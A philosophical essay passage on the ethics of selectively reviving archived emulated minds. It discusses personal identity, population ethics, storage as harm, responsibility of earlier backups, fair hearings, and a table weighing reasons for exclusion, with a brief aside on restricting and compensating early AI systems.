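Whether an archived mind has a claim to return depends largely on whether the revived mind would be the same person. Bostrom and Shulman think that an emulated person can survive being archived and revived, much as a patient survives a coma. If they are right, Ruth has a claim like that of a patient who will recover if a doctor wakes her. If a restored Ruth would instead be a new person with Ruth's memories, choosing whom to restore is more like deciding which children to have.

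That second kind of choice raises what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government uses up a country's resources, and people two centuries later have hard lives that are still worth living. Under a more careful policy, couples would have met and conceived at different times, so different people would have been born. The people with hard lives can't easily say that the policy harmed them, because without it they would never have existed.

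The non-identity problem arises for new minds that restorers might make. A mind designed to support B could not complain that its makers should have given it other opinions, since they would then have made a different mind. The problem does not arise for Ruth, who existed before anyone drew up a list. She would be better off on the list than off it, and she is the same woman in both cases. Extra copies of her are an intermediate case. Once one Ruth is running, a second has at most a weak claim to be started, although she would have a strong claim not to be deleted once she was running.

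Theories of population ethics disagree about whether archived minds should take priority over new ones. On the total view, people should maximise the sum of wellbeing, so an archived mind has no priority over an equally happy new one. Followers of that view might even fill the machines with what Bostrom and Shulman call super-beneficiaries, digital minds that gain far more wellbeing from the same resources than humans do. On person-affecting views, which give priority to people who exist regardless of the choice, archived minds come first if being in storage counts as existing.

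In practice, a compromise may require little sacrifice from either side. Bostrom and Shulman compare giving all resources to super-beneficiaries with giving them 99.99% and humans 0.01%. The second option is almost as good on the total view, and in a rich enough future it might be nearly as good for humans as having everything. The same reasoning supports restoring the minds left in the archive. Once a restored society has room for 100 million minds, the 990,000 still in storage would need about 1% of its places.

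### Storage as killing, imprisonment or delay

If restorers have room for only 10,000 of a million stored minds, they have to leave 990,000 in storage. Because they didn't destroy the data centres, they are failing to rescue those people rather than killing them. Similarly, when a hospital has too few ventilators, patients who lose a fair draw for one have no complaint against the doctor, but patients passed over because of how they voted do, even if the same number die.

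Once there is spare hardware, keeping someone in storage because she opposes B is like keeping a patient sedated because of her politics. Most people think death harms a person killed in her sleep, even though she feels nothing, because it deprives her of the life she would have had. Ruth loses the same thing if restorers never wake her, which is a reason to reject the objection that she cannot be harmed because she feels nothing.

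Storage is gentler than prison in that a stored mind does not suffer or lose years of its life. But it is also harsher, because a stored mind cannot act or know its own situation. A prisoner can appeal, write to a newspaper and be visited by her children, and in some countries she can vote. Even the worst-treated dissident knows that she is in a cell and can hope to outlive the government.

Delay would harm Ruth less, because she would still have all her remaining years when she woke. She would lose her place among people she knew, and any say in laws passed in the meantime. Those losses would be smaller if restorers held back whole families and communities together, but selection by opinion would often separate husbands from wives. The archive may also be destroyed before she is restored. With the 1% yearly chance of destruction assumed earlier, a fifty-year delay means about a 40% chance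 of never returning.

### Beliefs, acts and the date of the backup

Liberal legal systems punish people for what they do. The opponents of B have done nothing except disagree, so leaving them in storage as a punishment would be unjust even if B were the better policy. Denazification mixed belief and conduct, because tribunals considered both membership of Nazi organisations and individual acts. The French authorities rejected automatic sanctions for whole categories of people and judged each case on its merits.

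A restored person's guilt for a crime committed after the backup is harder to judge if he was already planning the crime when he was backed up. Suppose a general backed himself up in years 5, 8 and 12, began planning an attack in year 7 and launched it in year 11. The man in the year-12 file launched the attack and remembers it. The man in the year-8 file had a plan and might be guilty of conspiracy. The man in the year-5 file had never thought of attacking anyone, though he may well attack in similar circumstances.

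Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies could share responsibility. The law already holds old people responsible for what they did when young, and related copies may resemble each other more than an old person resembles his much younger self. This is a reason to hold the year-8 general partly responsible. But unlike an old person blamed for his youth, the general would be blamed for a future he had not yet lived through and could still have refused. The argument is weaker still for the year-5 general, who had nothing to refuse.

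A society may restrict someone dangerous without claiming that he is guilty, as it does when it quarantines a person with an infectious disease. It should then use the mildest restriction that works and compensate him afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman apply a similar idea to AI systems. Developers may need to restrict early systems for public safety, but could owe them compensation, and could save copies of those systems to benefit once the danger has passed. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, consider it hard to avoid both dangerous AI and the mistreatment of AI that deserves moral consideration. Storing systems to revive later would make this easier only if somebody kept the promise to revive them.

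Selective restoration might also deter war. Leaders with backups have less to fear from a war than leaders without them, and a rule that whoever starts one is restored last would give them a reason to hesitate. People would have to know the rule beforehand, and it would have to apply only to acts, because a rule against opinions would mainly lead people to hide them.

### Judges who cannot hear the other side

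If restorers revive only minds that support one set of values, the new society will unanimously approve of the choice. That approval is no evidence that the restorers chose well, because opponents of those values could have produced equal approval by reviving only their own side. Bostrom and Shulman similarly warn that someone can engineer a digital mind's consent, so consent alone does not protect the mind's interests.

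A useful test of a rule for choosing whom to restore is whether restorers would accept it if their opponents applied it. Both sides could probably accept a rule that excluded people who had attacked a data centre, but neither would accept one that excluded people with dangerous views, because each would expect the other to decide which views were dangerous.

Some views, such as wanting to delete every stored mind that disagrees, are harder to treat as mere opinions. A majority who held this view could vote to carry out the deletion. Loewenstein's argument applies most directly here, because the deleted minds could not return and vote the other way at the next election. But a constitution could forbid deletion and keep those who hold this view away from the controls while letting them live in the society.

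The people on the denazification tribunals were not neutral either, since they belonged to parties the Nazis had suppressed, but defendants could at least respond to the charges. Restorers can offer suspects the same right using little of their capacity. Giving 1,000 suspects ten days each to read the evidence and reply would take 10,000 mind-days, which is one day's capacity for a society with 10,000 places. Anyone who lost could be stored again as a new snapshot taken after the hearing, so that they would remember it and could appeal later.

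### Office, delay and permanent storage

Restorers could exclude someone from office, delay her revival or never revive her. A reason that justifies the mildest of these may not justify the others.

| Reason for exclusion | Ban from office | Delayed revival | Permanent storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to policy B | No | No | No |
| Too few places | No | Yes, by lottery | No, once the hardware has grown |
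| Danger to others | Yes | If a ban and supervision would not be enough | If nobody could ever run the mind safely |
| Proven part in the catastrophe | Yes | Yes, after a hearing | Only if death is an acceptable punishment |

The evidence from Germany and eastern Europe is about the first column, and even there it is mixed. There are also milder options than a ban. *Lustration systems and trust* (2012) distinguishes between dismissing tainted officials, exposing their past and letting them confess, and a restored society could use any of these. An engineer who had helped plan the war could repair the cooling system under supervision, so the society would keep her skills without giving her authority. A ban would not stop her from teaching, making friends or persuading people, but free societies normally allow even their critics to do these things.

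The argument from danger would justify delaying the restoration of too many people. Suppose another war would take two years from each of a million minds, or two million mind-years in total. Keeping one person in storage for a year takes at most one mind-year. By that arithmetic, restorers should store anyone whose yearly chance of starting a war exceeds one in two million, which might include many angry or ambitious people who will never hurt anyone. Human governments could use the same calculation to justify locking people up, but most legal systems instead require evidence of a crime or a serious, specific threat. Restorers who want to delay someone because she might be dangerous should have to meet a similar standard, set a date for review and wake her at that review so that she can speak.

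Permanent storage is much harder to argue for. Scarcity ends when the hardware grows, and a later society will probably have better ways of guarding against dangerous people. It could run the general on an isolated machine, with company if anyone volunteered, where he could not get weapons or vote. Some people would prefer storage to that life, but they could be asked. Retribution would then be the only reason left to keep him off forever, and it could not justify storing a backup he made before he ever thought of the war.
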